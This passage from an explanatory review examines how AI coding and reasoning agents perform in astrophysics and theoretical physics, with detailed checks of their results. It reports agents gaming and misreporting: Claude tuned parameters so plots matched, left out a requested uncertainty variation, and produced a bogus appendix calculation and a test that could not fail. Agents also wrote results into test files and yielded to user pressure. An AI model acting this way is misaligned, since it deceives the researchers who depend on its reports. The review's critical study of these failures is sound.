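These results come from simulations that the system had not used during the search, so the gains are not just a fit to the training example. The search that started from standard reconstruction improved on it by 23%, but the result was still slightly worse than iterative reconstruction, a well-known method that the language models never proposed. The 2.8% gain from starting with iterative reconstruction is more useful, since Li and colleagues know of no better human algorithm of this type.

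That improved version has weaknesses. On a finer grid it did worse than the original at small scales, and its score in a point-by-point comparison with the true field fell from 0.660 to 0.639. For the hot gas, Li and colleagues started from a simplified version of the published method, so the 63% drop in error does not show that they beat the published method itself. The radio result is the strongest of the four. The new algorithm beat both human methods they tested and needed only nine adjustable parameters, though the simulations used a simple model of the foregrounds.

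A poorly chosen score can also make the search favor bad algorithms. At first, Li and colleagues gave every scale equal weight when they averaged r(k). The system found algorithms that did slightly better at small scales by doing much worse at large ones, where most of the useful signal lies. Penalizing poor results at large scales stopped this. The agent in Nguyen's project had also met its numerical target in a way the physicist did not want.

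The system writes a report on each algorithm it finds, but a physicist has to read the code. One report justified a correction for the effect of galaxy motions on redshift, although the simulations did not include that effect. Nobody has yet shown that any of these algorithms improves a measurement from real data.

### Which jobs have a reference answer

Coding jobs differ in how much of the answer somebody already knows.

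| Job | Available reference | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a program or adapt it to new hardware | The old program, run on the same input | Errors in the old program, and inputs that nobody tests |
| Rewrite a published method | An independent program | Corrections tuned to the test cases |
| Improve an algorithm | Simulations with a known answer | Differences between the simulations and the sky |
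| Run an existing program on a new problem | A solved example close to the new case | Settings and units that differ from the example |
| Write new code for known equations | Standard test problems | Combinations of effects outside those problems |
| Code a new model or method | None for the full result | Assumptions that the code and its tests share |

Translated code has the best reference to check against, the original program. *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (2026) presents a system that compares every translated piece with the original Fortran. *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code* (2026) takes the same approach to a much larger program. Someone still has to decide how large a difference to accept, because a GPU can give slightly different numbers from the original hardware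 even when the code has no bug.

New code for known equations is harder to check, but checking it is still feasible. *Aether.jl* (Ho 2026) describes a program built from scratch to simulate gas, dust and magnetic fields. Coding agents wrote the code, working interactively with Ho, who then ran the program on a standard suite of test problems. On a single GPU, it is at least as fast as comparable C++ programs. The tests support its use for similar problems, but a new simulation may combine effects that the tests covered only separately.

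An agent coding a new model or method often has to write its own tests, and these can repeat its mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed attempts to write programs for finite element analysis, an engineering method for calculating stresses and similar quantities. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption. One such program passed its own tests and then failed four of five independent checks. The 28.5% is a share of failed attempts, not of all programs. Zhou records a cruder case, in which agents wrote scientific results directly into test files and the reviewing agent rejected them.

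Undetected early mistakes can damage everything built on them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, and completed fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. Agent code that had passed verification was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. A scientist who develops a new method with an agent should therefore test each part before adding the next, starting with a special case that can be solved by hand.

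## Analysing telescope data

The correct result of a telescope observation isn't known in advance, so researchers usually check an analysis against a published result from the same observations. Zhou tested the X-ray pipeline this way, comparing 14 quantities for the black hole system Cygnus X-1 with the published values. All 14 agreed within 3σ, but every polarization degree was lower than the published one.

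### From photons to a polarization

The black hole in Cygnus X-1 pulls gas from a companion star into a disc. Much hotter gas nearby, called the corona, produces most of the X-rays. Their polarization depends on the corona's shape, because X-rays that scatter repeatedly within a flat cloud of gas come out with their electric fields partly lined up.

The Imaging X-ray Polarimetry Explorer (IXPE), a US-Italian satellite, measures this alignment. Inside its detectors, an X-ray knocks an electron out of a gas atom, and the electron tends to fly off along the direction of the X-ray's electric field. If the X-rays are polarized, more electron tracks point in one direction than in others. An analysis adds up the track angles φ of all the events:

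I = Σ w, Q = Σ 2w cos(2φ) / μ, U = Σ 2w sin(2φ) / μ

PD = √(Q² + U²) / I

PD, the polarization degree, is the share of the X-rays that is polarized. Q and U together also give the polarization angle. The modulation factor μ corrects for the detector, which records an imperfect pattern even from fully polarized X-rays. Each event has a weight w, which the simplest analysis sets to 1 for every event. A weighted analysis gives more influence to events with clearer tracks. Astronomers use both. For example, *Unveiling the Accretion Architecture of GS 1354--64* (2026) uses unweighted events to measure the polarization directly and weighted events to fit the spectrum.

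*Polarized x-rays constrain the disk-jet geometry in the black hole x-ray binary* (Krawczynski, Muleri and colleagues, 2022) reports the Cygnus X-1 measurement that the pipeline had to reproduce. The team found a polarization degree of about 4%, while theory had predicted 1% or less. The polarization angle matched the direction of the system's radio jet to within about 5°. They concluded that the corona spreads out at right angles to the jet. In their models, such high polarization also requires the inner disc to have an inclination of more than 45°, but the binary orbit's inclination is only about 27°.

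Zhou told the agents to compare their results with the published ones without adjusting the analysis to match, and to flag any gap larger than 3σ. The agents wrote six tools and extended the program that loads the data. They subtracted the background, calculated the polarization from weighted events and repeated the May measurement with XSPEC, a standard program for fitting X-ray spectra. The table shows eight of the 14 comparisons, with z as defined in the first section.

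| Quantity | Pipeline | Published | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, May 2022 | 3.37 ± 0.20% | 4.01 ± 0.20% | −2.29 |
| PD, June 2022 | 3.73 ± 0.30% | 3.84 ± 0.31% | −0.25 |
| PD, both months | 3.46 ± 0.17% | 3.95 ± 0.17% | −2.09 |
| PD in May, 2–3 keV only | 2.58 ± 0.25% | 3.5 ± 0.3% | −2.36 |
| PD in May, 4–6 keV only | 3.76 ± 0.28% | 4.7 ± 0.3% | −2.31 |
| Increase in PD per keV | 0.53 ± 0.11% | 0.58 ± 0.15% | −0.24 |
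| Angle, May 2022 | −20.5 ± 1.7° | −20.7 ± 1.4° | +0.11 |
| Angle, both months | −21.7 ± 1.4° | −22.2 ± 1.2° | +0.26 |

All four angles agree within 0.5σ, which supports the published orientation of the corona. The other ten quantities, which describe the polarization degree or its change with energy, are all below the published values.

### Why agreement within 3σ is a weak test

For the May observation, the rounded values give

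z = (3.37 − 4.01) / √(0.20² + 0.20²) = −0.64 / 0.283 = −2.26

Zhou used unrounded values and obtained −2.29. Two separate observations of an unchanging source would differ by at least this much about 2% of the time, so a gap of this size would not be alarming.

But the pipeline and Krawczynski and colleagues analysed the same photons, so the noise they share cancels in the difference between the two results. This makes the uncertainty of that difference smaller:

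σ_diff² = σ_a² + σ_b² − 2ρσ_aσ_b

Here ρ measures how much of the noise the two analyses share, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The z-scores in the table assume ρ = 0. With ρ = 0.5, the uncertainty of the difference falls to 0.20 and the May gap becomes 3.2σ. With ρ = 0.9, it falls to 0.089 and the gap becomes 7.2σ. Identical methods would give ρ = 1 and no gap. A 3σ limit that assumes ρ = 0 can therefore miss a real difference between two methods.

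The ten low values are weaker evidence of such a difference than they appear, because they overlap. The four energy bands make up the May result, and the May result makes up most of the combined one, so the ten values amount to far fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence. The 1-in-1,024 chance of all ten falling on the low side would apply only if the measurements were independent.

The pipeline reported the offset as systematic but did not find its cause. Zhou, Domine, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the event weighting in the companion study, *A Pipeline for the AI-Assisted Analysis of Imaging X-ray Polarimetry Explorer Observations*, which Zhou co-wrote. Weighting should make a measurement more precise without shifting its average value, provided that μ is calculated for the same weights. A systematic offset therefore suggests that at least one of the two analyses is biased.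 The offset was 16% in May and 3% in June, though noise that the two analyses do not share may explain the difference.

Later observations tend to support the published value. *Variability of X-ray polarization of Cyg X-1* (Kravtsov, 2025) reported a polarization of about 4% in the state that Cygnus X-1 was in during 2022, based on a campaign of 13 observations up to 2024. The new data make chance a less likely explanation for the higher figure, but they cannot rule out a bias in the method, because the paper also uses PCUBE, the algorithm that the pipeline used with weights.

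Zhou also ran the request six more times, three of them with weaker models in the main roles. The runs recovered between 8 and 14 of the quantities and listed the rest as not measured. The polarization degrees were low in all six. This only weakly confirms the lower values, because every run started with the same data and tools.

The choice between the two values can change which models of the corona a study accepts. *The shape and velocity of black hole coronas* (2026) requires models to produce a polarization of 4.01 ± 0.20%. The pipeline's May value is below 4.01% by 3.2 times that uncertainty, so a model that matched it well would be rejected.

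Code written by people has silent errors too. A human-written function for Zhou's toolkit left out one of IXPE's three detectors and added uncertainties instead of their squares. A person noticed the errors, and the coding agent fixed them.

### A correlation with an absorbed source in it

Zhou next asked whether black hole systems with harder X-ray spectra are more strongly polarized. For US$45 in model fees, the pipeline analysed 29 IXPE observations of six systems. It measured the hardness of each spectrum from the count rates below and above 4 keV, S and H:

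HR = (H − S) / (H + S)

Polarization rose with hardness in the 24 observations where it was detected. The rank correlation was 0.947, where 1 means that ranking the observations by either quantity gives the same order. The probability of such a strong correlation by chance was about 2.5 in a trillion.

However, the pipeline had not corrected the hardness for absorption. Gas between us and a source absorbs low-energy X-rays more strongly than high-energy ones. Suppose a source would give 60 counts per second below 4 keV and 40 above it without absorption, so that HR is −0.20. If gas absorbs half of the low-energy X-rays and none of the high-energy ones, HR rises to +0.14, although the source has not changed.

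One of the six systems, 4U 1630–47, lies behind a lot of gas, which absorbs low-energy X-rays and made its two observations look harder than the hard state of Cygnus X-1. They also had high polarization, so they sat at the top right of the plot and strengthened the trend. The pipeline did not detect the problem. The tiny chance probability could not rule it out, because it only measures how likely the points were to line up at random.

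Following one system as its spectrum changes is a better test, because the absorbing gas then affects the result less. The correlation holds within Cygnus X-1 and within Swift J1727.8–1613, but is not significant within LMC X-3. Earlier papers had already found that the polarization of Swift J1727.8–1613 fell as its spectrum softened, so part of the pipeline's conclusion still holds. The pipeline of Domine and colleagues analysed the same 29 observations, and its reviewing agent did raise the possibility that mixing different systems had produced the combined trend.

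### Looking for changes over time

In another analysis, the pipeline cut six long observations into segments of 5,000 seconds and tested whether the polarization stayed constant. It compared Q/I and U/I instead of PD, which noise pushes upward because it cannot be negative. In five observations the polarization was consistent with being constant. In the sixth, variation at least as large as the observed amount had a probability of only 0.0079 if nothing was changing. With six chances to find such a value, the probability becomes

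1 − (1 − 0.0079)⁶ = 0.046

and Zhou calls the variation marginal.

The probabilities for the five constant results lie between 0.75 and 0.98. If the uncertainties were correct, such values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at least five of six would exceed 0.75 in only about one in 200 sets of six. The pipeline's uncertainties may therefore be too large, which would make real changes harder to detect. Six observations are too few to be sure, and the 0.75 threshold was chosen after seeing the results.

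The most expensive run cost US$377 and took 12 hours. It searched for a delay between changes in Q/I and changes in U/I, which would mean that the polarization direction rotates. Zhou knew of no published measurement to compare the result with. Of the 45 observations the pipeline could read, only 11 had enough events. The pipeline split one of these in two and tested the resulting 12 segments.

An observation of Cygnus X-3 showed a correlation at a delay of 57,700 seconds, or 16 hours. To find out how often chance would produce one as strong, the pipeline shuffled the time order of the U/I values 1,000 times and repeated the search. The resulting probability was 0.006, below the pipeline's threshold of 0.01. Accounting for the 12 segments tested raises it to 0.07, so the pipeline reported a candidate rather than a detection. Even 0.07 may be too low, because real polarization can drift slowly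 and two slow drifts can line up by accident, but shuffling removes one of the drifts.

The instructions may explain some of this caution. Zhou told the agents that finding no delay was "the expected, correct, and publishable outcome" and that they should not adjust the test to get a detection. The run does not show what the pipeline would have reported without those instructions.

### An expansion rate from calibrated distances

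Rawat and Flek tested CMBAgent on four problems that required fitting a physical model to data, with five runs of each. In the supernova problem, CMBAgent had to fit Union2.1, a public collection of Type Ia supernovae, and report the expansion rate H₀ and the share of dark energy Ω_Λ. The first section explained that a change in the assumed brightness of the supernovae can cancel a change in H₀. The distance modulus, the usual measure of distance in such data, makes the cancellation easy to see:

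distance modulus = m − M = 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs)

Here m is a supernova's apparent magnitude, M is its absolute magnitude (its true brightness), and d is its distance. Higher magnitudes are fainter. Every predicted distance is proportional to 1/H₀, so raising H₀ from 70 to 75 lowers every distance modulus by 5 log₁₀(75/70) = 0.15. Dark energy affects the predicted distance moduli of distant supernovae more than those of nearby ones. The predictions in the table assume that space is flat.

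| Redshift | H₀ = 70, Ω_Λ = 0.72 | H₀ = 75, Ω_Λ = 0.72 | H₀ = 70, Ω_Λ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.32 | 38.17 | 38.30 |
| 0.5 | 42.28 | 42.13 | 42.19 |
| 1.0 | 44.13 | 43.98 | 43.98 |

Making every supernova intrinsically 0.15 magnitudes fainter restores the original apparent magnitudes in the third column, but not in the fourth. Supernovae can therefore measure Ω_Λ even if their true brightness is unknown. The four runs that finished gave values of Ω_Λ close to 0.722, compared with the published 0.720 ± 0.020. As with Cygnus X-1, such close agreement is the least one should expect, because the published value comes from the same supernovae.

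As the first section noted, Rawat and Flek fault the runs for freeing H₀, although their own prompt asks for that. The H₀ value is also too precise to reflect only the flat prior, which is how they explain it. A flat prior from 50 to 90 would give an uncertainty of about 11.5, its standard deviation. The run they show in detail gave 69.99 ± 0.34, an uncertainty 34 times smaller.

The fitted H₀ is precise because whoever prepared the file had already chosen a value for the supernovae's absolute magnitude, M. According to the prompt, the file lists distance moduli, which can't be calculated from apparent magnitudes without M. A fit to these distances returns the H₀ that matches the chosen M, and 69.99 is what one would expect if the calibration had assumed H₀ = 70. If the supernovae had been assumed to be intrinsically 0.15 magnitudes fainter, the same fit would have given 75, with almost the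 same small uncertainty.

The remaining criticism is that CMBAgent presented H₀ as if it were as reliable as Ω_Λ, although H₀ depends on a calibration that the fit assumed. An uncertainty of 0.34 in H₀ implies that astronomers know the true brightness to 0.01 magnitudes, and nothing in the run supported that. The prompt asked for comments on the results, so CMBAgent had an obvious place for a warning.

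### A galaxy, a planet catalogue and gravitational lenses

The other three problems produced wrong or incomplete results, and Rawat and Flek found that CMBAgent did not warn about them.

| Problem | Runs with results | Published result | CMBAgent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of a galaxy's dark matter halo, log₁₀ of solar masses | 5 of 5 | 11.97 ± 0.15 | 10.0 to 12.9 |
| Planet mass at which the relation with radius changes, in Earth masses | 5 of 5 | 127 ± 17 | about 118, 127 and 203 in three runs; unclear unit in another |
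| Velocity of stars in lensing galaxies, inferred divided by observed | 1 of 5 | 1.019 ± 0.008 | about 1.05 |

The galaxy problem used the rotation of NGC 3198, a nearby spiral. The speed at each distance from the centre shows how much mass lies inside that distance. CMBAgent had to fit the dark matter halo's total mass and its concentration, or how strongly the mass gathers towards the centre. These two parameters are partly degenerate, meaning that different combinations can give similar rotation speeds. The published halo has a concentration of 6.8, while one run found 8.5 times as much mass with a concentration of 1.19. At 45 kiloparsecs from the centre (about 150,000 light years), the standard formula gives rotation speeds of about 155 km/s for the published halo and 151 km/s for the heavier one. At 30 kiloparsecs, the speeds are 149 and 126 km/s, so good data there can help to distinguish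 the two halos.

The degeneracy that Rawat and Flek blame for the failure can't fully explain it. With the same data, model and priors, every correct fit should give the same posterior, and a strong degeneracy would make that posterior wide. The five runs instead gave masses that differ by a factor of almost 800, and the run with the concentration of 1.19 gave a mass with a stated uncertainty of only about 15%. The runs must have set up the problem differently, or some must have stopped before the fit had settled. The prompt sets no limits on either parameter, so different priors are one possible reason. One run reached the upper limit of its range at a concentration of 30, a clear sign that the limit had influenced the answer. Another run's output described the range of good fits as elongated, but none of the outputs included a warning that the result was unphysical.

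In the run with the heavy halo, the fitted curve looked acceptable even though dark matter dominated at every radius. Repeating the fit would have exposed the problem without a reference value.

For the planets, CMBAgent fitted two power laws relating radius to mass, one for Neptune-like planets and one for Jupiter-like planets. The Neptune-like slope was stable across runs at about 0.60, compared with the published 0.67 ± 0.05. The Jupiter-like slope was unstable, and one run found +0.368 compared with the published −0.06. With the published slope, doubling a giant planet's mass shrinks its radius by about 4%, whereas with that run's slope the radius would grow by 29%.

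Another run gave the logarithm of the mass where the two laws meet as 4.94, a value that Rawat and Flek could not compare with the other runs. If the logarithm is base 10, the mass is about 87,000 Earth masses, far too much for any planet. If it is a natural logarithm, the mass is about 140 Earth masses, within 1σ of the published value. The fit may therefore have been correct but incompletely labelled.

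The lensing problem concerned galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into a ring. In a simple model, the angular radius of the ring gives the typical speed σ of the stars in the lensing galaxy:

θ = 4π (σ / c)² D_ls / D_s

D_ls is the distance from the lens to the source, D_s is the distance from us to the source, and c is the speed of light. The only run that finished produced speeds about 5% above the observed ones on average, whereas the published excess is 1.9%. Rawat and Flek note that the predicted ring sizes matched the observed ones more closely, and take this as a sign that the model was set up correctly. The match is weak evidence because CMBAgent adjusted one speed per galaxy to fit one ring per galaxy, so the rings would have matched even if every distance had been wrong. The speed comparison is more informative because the fit did not use the observed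 speeds.

### Results without a published answer

Agents have also produced results that no earlier measurement can check, such as Goodman's spiral-arm map. She told Sokol it was "the single best map of spiral arm kinematics ever", by a factor of about 100. When his article appeared in June 2026, her group was still planning the papers, so outsiders had no published method to examine. A useful test would add known arm motions to a simulated galaxy, include the patterns that the Milky Way leaves in such data, and check whether ChatGPT's fit recovers the motions.

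*AstroGenesis* gives worked examples of its data analysis and modelling of blazars, but its two reported benchmarks test only the literature search. The search placed at least one relevant paper in its top five results for 76.6% of questions about a single paper and 79.2% of questions that could require several.

Amateur astronomers have used agents to search for planets around other stars. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the starlight, and this dip in brightness repeats with every orbit. OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra* describes two such searches that used the company's own products. Kevin Bond, an engineer at OpenAI, used Codex to compare published search methods and combine them in a program. One agent then scanned about 100,000 stars observed by NASA's Kepler telescope, and another examined the signals it found.

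The search flagged more than 200 signals, ten of them from planets that astronomers had already confirmed. Those ten show that the program can detect real planets, but not how many it misses, because OpenAI does not say how many known planets orbit the stars that Bond searched. They also don't show how many of the other signals are false alarms.

Two candidates stood out. One is a dip every 13.8 days in the light of a star about half the size of the Sun. If a planet causes it, the planet is about 2.4 times as wide as Earth and blocks roughly 0.2% of the light. The other dip repeats every 4.8 days and would fit a planet smaller than Neptune. An astronomer at the SETI Institute found both signals in an independent search of the Kepler data, so an error in Bond's program is unlikely to explain them. But both searches used the same telescope's measurements, and two stars passing in front of each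 other or a temperature change aboard the telescope can produce a similar dip.

Ethan Byrd, the founder of a software company, used Astra to design searches of data on about 19 million stars, mostly from NASA's TESS satellite and other public archives. The first pass produced 49 candidates. Byrd sent one to researchers on the TESS mission, who have not yet analysed it.

None of these candidates is a confirmed planet yet, and OpenAI says confirming Bond's two could take months or years. To check a candidate, astronomers can predict when its star should dim again and watch for the dimming with another telescope. They can also look for the small shifts in the star's spectrum that an orbiting planet's gravity would cause.

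## Doing a theoretical calculation

In theoretical physics the result is often a formula, and there is usually no older program or measurement to check a new formula against. The best-documented attempt to have an agent derive one comes from collider physics, not astrophysics. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, describes how Matthew Schwartz had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a calculation about the debris of particle collisions over two weeks in December 2025. The problem had an established method and was of the kind he gives second-year graduate students.

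### The Sudakov shoulder

When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they can produce a quark, an antiquark and one or more gluons. Each energetic one turns into a jet, a narrow spray of particles. The C-parameter describes the shape of the debris with a single number:

C = (3/2) Σ |p_i| |p_j| sin²θ_ij / (Σ |p_k|)²

Here p_i is the momentum of particle i, θ_ij is the angle between particles i and j, and the upper sum runs over all pairs, counting each pair twice. Two back-to-back jets give C = 0, and debris spread evenly in all directions gives C = 1. For three equal jets 120° apart, the upper sum is 6 × 3/4 = 4.5 and the lower one is 3² = 9, so C = 3/4. This is the highest value three particles can give, so a collision with C above 3/4 must produce at least four.

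The simplest prediction, which allows only three particles, therefore drops abruptly to zero at C = 3/4. The next approximation adds a fourth particle and fills in the region above, but its prediction becomes infinite at the edge. Relative to the height of the drop, its largest terms are

(α_s / 2π) [(17/3) ln²c + (47/6) ln c], with c = (8/3)(C − 3/4)

where α_s, about 0.118, is the strength of the strong nuclear force. At C = 0.7875 this "correction" is 23% of the height of the drop. At C = 0.75375 it is 158%, and at C = 0.750375 it is 406%. Catani and Webber described the problem in 1997 and called such points Sudakov shoulders.

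Physicists fix this with resummation. Each further order of the approximation brings higher powers of ln c, and adding up the largest of these terms from every order gives a smooth curve. Schwartz wanted to sum the two largest series of these terms for the C-parameter, an accuracy called next-to-leading logarithmic.

### From 102 tasks to a first draft

Schwartz first asked all the frontier models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and all of them failed. He then set rules for supervising Claude Code. He could type instructions and paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini, but he could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations.

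Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each wrote a plan, and the models merged the best ideas into one. Claude then divided this plan into 102 tasks in seven stages. It kept a file of notes for each task and a summary for each stage, so it could look up earlier results instead of keeping them in its context window.

Claude's first tasks were to study earlier papers. Its notes for the first task, Anthropic's *Task 1.1*, summarise a 2022 paper in which Bhattacharya, Schwartz and Zhang resummed the shoulders of two other measures of shape, thrust and heavy jet mass. Its notes for the second, Anthropic's *Task 1.2*, summarise Catani and Webber's paper.

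Working through the stages took about two and a half hours, and even this part needed supervision. Claude declared the first stage finished after seven of its 14 tasks. Later it crashed, lost its place and tried to merge two tasks into one. Schwartz told it to do one task at a time and show him each summary before going on.

For a numerical comparison, Claude compiled EVENT2, an old Fortran program that simulates these collisions. It ran the program well but struggled with factors of 2 and sorting events into bins. After a few tries, the simulation agreed with the theory.

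By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. Before each new section, Schwartz had Claude compare the text with its task notes, and Claude often found formulas that didn't match. The draft of 22 December, *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (Schwartz, 2025), is 72 pages long, and its plots matched expectations. Schwartz says the draft looked professional at first, but not once he read it.

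### Plots that were too good

He first noticed a term containing ln 3 that seemed wrong. When he pressed Claude about it, Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem". It had adjusted parameters until the plots matched instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch.

After a few more days of corrections, Claude found no more errors when asked. It also plotted the final prediction with an uncertainty band, which estimates the effect of the terms that the calculation leaves out. The prediction depends slightly on three energy scales that the physicist has to choose: a hard scale for the original collision, a jet scale for the spread within each jet, and a soft scale for low-energy gluons. An exact calculation would not depend on these scales, so the amount the result changes when they are varied shows roughly how much the omitted terms matter.

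Schwartz had asked for all three variations. Claude decided that the hard variation made the band too wide and left it out. It then changed the curve because it wasn't smooth enough. The only clue Schwartz gives to how he found out is that the plots were "too good". The corrected plot looks much like the false one, so a reader who saw only the false plot would have had little reason to doubt it.

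The final paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), restores the hard scale and varies it by a factor of two up and down. The band covers the results from every valid combination of settings in a grid of 495, and is about ±15–20% wide for C between 0.75 and 0.85.

### The wrong jet functions

The most serious error was in the formula at the start of the calculation. Near the shoulder, the collision rate factorizes, meaning that it splits into parts that a physicist can calculate separately:

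rate = H ⊗ J_q ⊗ J_q ⊗ J_g ⊗ S

H describes the production of the three energetic particles. The three J functions describe the spread within the quark, antiquark and gluon jets, and S describes the soft gluons. The symbol ⊗ means adding up all the ways the parts can combine to give the same C.

Schwartz didn't spot the error at once because the formula looked natural. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. He took hours to confirm this, then fixed it with a short instruction telling Claude that its "collinear sector" was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated everything that depended on it.

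The December draft appears to contain this error. It reuses the jet functions from the 2022 paper on thrust and heavy jet mass, apart from a change of units, and treats only the soft function as new. In the final paper, the jet functions are new too. Their anomalous dimension, which determines how they change with the energy scale, has an extra term in ln 3 that shifts the total for the three jets from about −15.7 to −40.6.

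One of the two apparent checks that had supported the draft was its agreement with the logarithms that Catani and Webber found in 1997. But in the final paper's calculation of those logarithms, the ln 3 from the jets cancels the ln 3 from the soft function, so a draft that left out both terms would still agree.

The other check was internal. The energy scale is a matter of choice, so the changes in H, J and S must cancel. With the wrong jet functions, this condition predicted a value of 12C_F + 2β₀, or 94/3, for the soft function. An appendix to the draft then presented a "direct calculation" of the soft function with exactly the same result. The calculation ended in a statement about an integral I₀:

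I₀ = (12C_F + 2β₀) / (2C_F + C_A)

C_F = 4/3 and C_A = 3 are constants of the strong force, while β₀ depends on the number of quark types included in the calculation. The right side is therefore 5.53 for five types and 5.76 for four. But I₀ is an integral over the possible directions of a single gluon relative to three fixed jets, so it can't depend on the number of quark types. The integral is also infinite as printed, because its two parts both grow to positive infinity, though the text states that they cancel.

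The appendix is therefore bogus, since the evaluation it reports cannot have produced the stated number. The value was already available from the condition the appendix was supposed to test. Either model could have written the appendix, because Schwartz allowed GPT's calculations into the project. A physicist could have caught the problem without repeating the calculation, by asking why an integral over angles should depend on the number of quark types.

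### The other errors

Schwartz describes a long series of smaller mistakes. The table lists those that affected the physics or the checks.

| Error | How Schwartz found it |
|---|---|
| Documents meant to verify the formulas contained coefficients that were not in the paper | He asked for the expansion to known results and compared the documents with the paper |
| The draft asserted the effect of soft gluons on C without deriving it | The setup looked wrong to him, so he had Claude start from scratch |
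| The program used a simplified formula that passed its test automatically | Hours of debugging |
| A derivation started from an equation that holds only for three particles | He read the draft section by section |
| Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed some terms | He went through the calculations himself after all three had approved them |

The soft-gluon error was about direction. Claude had assumed that a gluon with energy ω raises C in proportion to ω/Q, where Q is the total energy, wherever the gluon goes. The correct increase is

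δC = (3/2) (ω/Q) k_x²

where k_x is the part of the gluon's direction that points out of the plane of the three jets. A gluon with 1% of the energy adds 0.015 to C if it leaves at right angles to the plane, and nothing if it stays in the plane.

The check on the simplified program is an example of a test that can't fail. Switching off resummation should reduce the full formula to the ordinary logarithms. But Claude had replaced the formula with those logarithms multiplied by a smoothing factor, so setting the factor to 1 returned them whether or not the rest of the physics was right.

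All three models missed the same terms, so having models check one another doesn't catch every error. Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in detail, and had GPT and Gemini check it before he did. He took agreement among the three as a good sign. But none of them seemed able to apply MS-bar subtraction, a standard procedure for removing infinities. The procedure removes a constant, log(4π), along with the infinity, and the models couldn't explain why a log(4π) was left over. Using several models did help elsewhere, when GPT solved the hardest integral in the soft function and Claude incorporated the solution.

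Claude also didn't identify which checks to run, so Schwartz had to name the standard ones, such as comparing the result with the known approximation or confirming that the energy scale cancels. Each check exposed bugs and took Claude about five minutes, while he would expect a student who didn't know the check to need two weeks. Repeatedly asking Claude to check again often helped, because it tended to stop after the first error. But if he kept pressing it on one point, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want, whether or not that answer was justified.

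### The final paper

Getting the results right took about a week. The project produced more than 110 drafts. It took 270 sessions and 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time, according to *The Vibe Physics Human Moat*, a blog post by thinkingaides that draws on figures from Schwartz's appendix. The paper came out on 5 January 2026.

It contains stronger checks than the draft. Claude subtracted the predicted logarithms from the EVENT2 simulation and looked at what remained as C approached 3/4 from above. A wrong coefficient would make the remainder keep growing, but it levelled off for each of the three combinations of constants that the calculation distinguishes. A second test, which could not have failed in its earlier version but now could, sets all the energy scales nearly equal to switch off resummation. The curve from the full formula then closely follows the ordinary logarithms.

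The paper is still missing a factor of 2. Substituting its equation for R(c), the factor that smooths the shoulder, into the formula for the collision rate gives a coefficient of 34/3 for ln²c. The paper then gives 17/3, the value that Catani and Webber found and the simulation supports. The two numerical checks agree with 17/3, so the error probably affects only the intermediate equations. Claude had made the same kind of mistake with EVENT2, and this one went uncorrected through 110 drafts and three models.

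Schwartz says that physicists are using the paper and that a follow-up project is comparing it with experimental data. That comparison can test the predicted curve, but it is less likely to expose a derivation error that drops out of the final prediction, as the ln 3 terms do for the known logarithms.

Claude did every step of Schwartz's project, which gave it more chances to go wrong and left a fuller record of its mistakes. Models did less in Steve Hsu's paper and in a paper on gluons from that winter, which Schwartz cites as a comparison. Andrew Strominger, a colleague of his at Harvard, wrote the gluon paper with others working with OpenAI. As Schwartz understands it, an unreleased GPT model did one difficult calculation in that paper largely by itself.

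### A rotating black hole

Cecilia Garraffo's problem was easier to state than Schwartz's but much harder to solve. In Einstein's theory of gravity, an exact formula known since 1963 describes spacetime around a rotating black hole. Garraffo wanted the equivalent for an alternative theory, Einstein-Gauss-Bonnet gravity. Sokol reports that she saw it as a practice case, because a method that worked there might also work for other alternatives and give physicists a new way to test them.

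She had already trained a neural network to find an approximate numerical solution, but it couldn't produce a formula, so she tried the best publicly available versions of Claude and ChatGPT. In her words, they "failed miserably", and Claude's answer was the bluff described in the first section.

Her result would have been easy to check. Anyone with the right software can substitute a proposed formula into the equations of the theory and see whether they hold, or compare it with the numerical solution. Schwartz had no such direct test for his factorization formula and needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. But an easy check isn't enough for success, because rejecting a wrong formula doesn't show how to find a better one.

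It is also possible that there is no compact formula to find. Sokol doesn't say which model versions Garraffo used or when. The article appeared in June 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so her result is weak evidence of what an agent could do with the problem now.

### Black holes in a small universe

Newer models have reportedly done better on a different black-hole problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* identifies them as the Hawking–Page transition at weak coupling and the spinless modular bootstrap. Anthropic says that in the second, the model found the exact limit of a technique physicists have used for more than 15 years to rule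 out theories of quantum gravity in a simplified universe.

The first concerns anti-de Sitter space, a universe with a particular negative curvature. According to a widely used conjecture, a theory of gravity in such a universe is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on its boundary. In 1983, Hawking and Page showed that when a large universe of this kind is heated, its gas of particles abruptly gives way to a black hole. In the boundary theory, the same change appears as the release of particles that the strong force had held together.

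Whether the change is also abrupt in a very small universe had been open since 2003. There the forces in the boundary theory are weak, so physicists can calculate with successive approximations. Close to the transition, the question comes down to a function of one variable:

S(u) = a|u|² + b|u|⁴

The quantity u is zero while the particles are bound, and the system settles where S is lowest. Heating lowers a. If b is positive, the minimum stays at u = 0 until a becomes negative, then moves away from zero gradually. If b is negative, S can fall below zero at a large value of u while a is still positive, and the system then jumps to that value in an abrupt transition.

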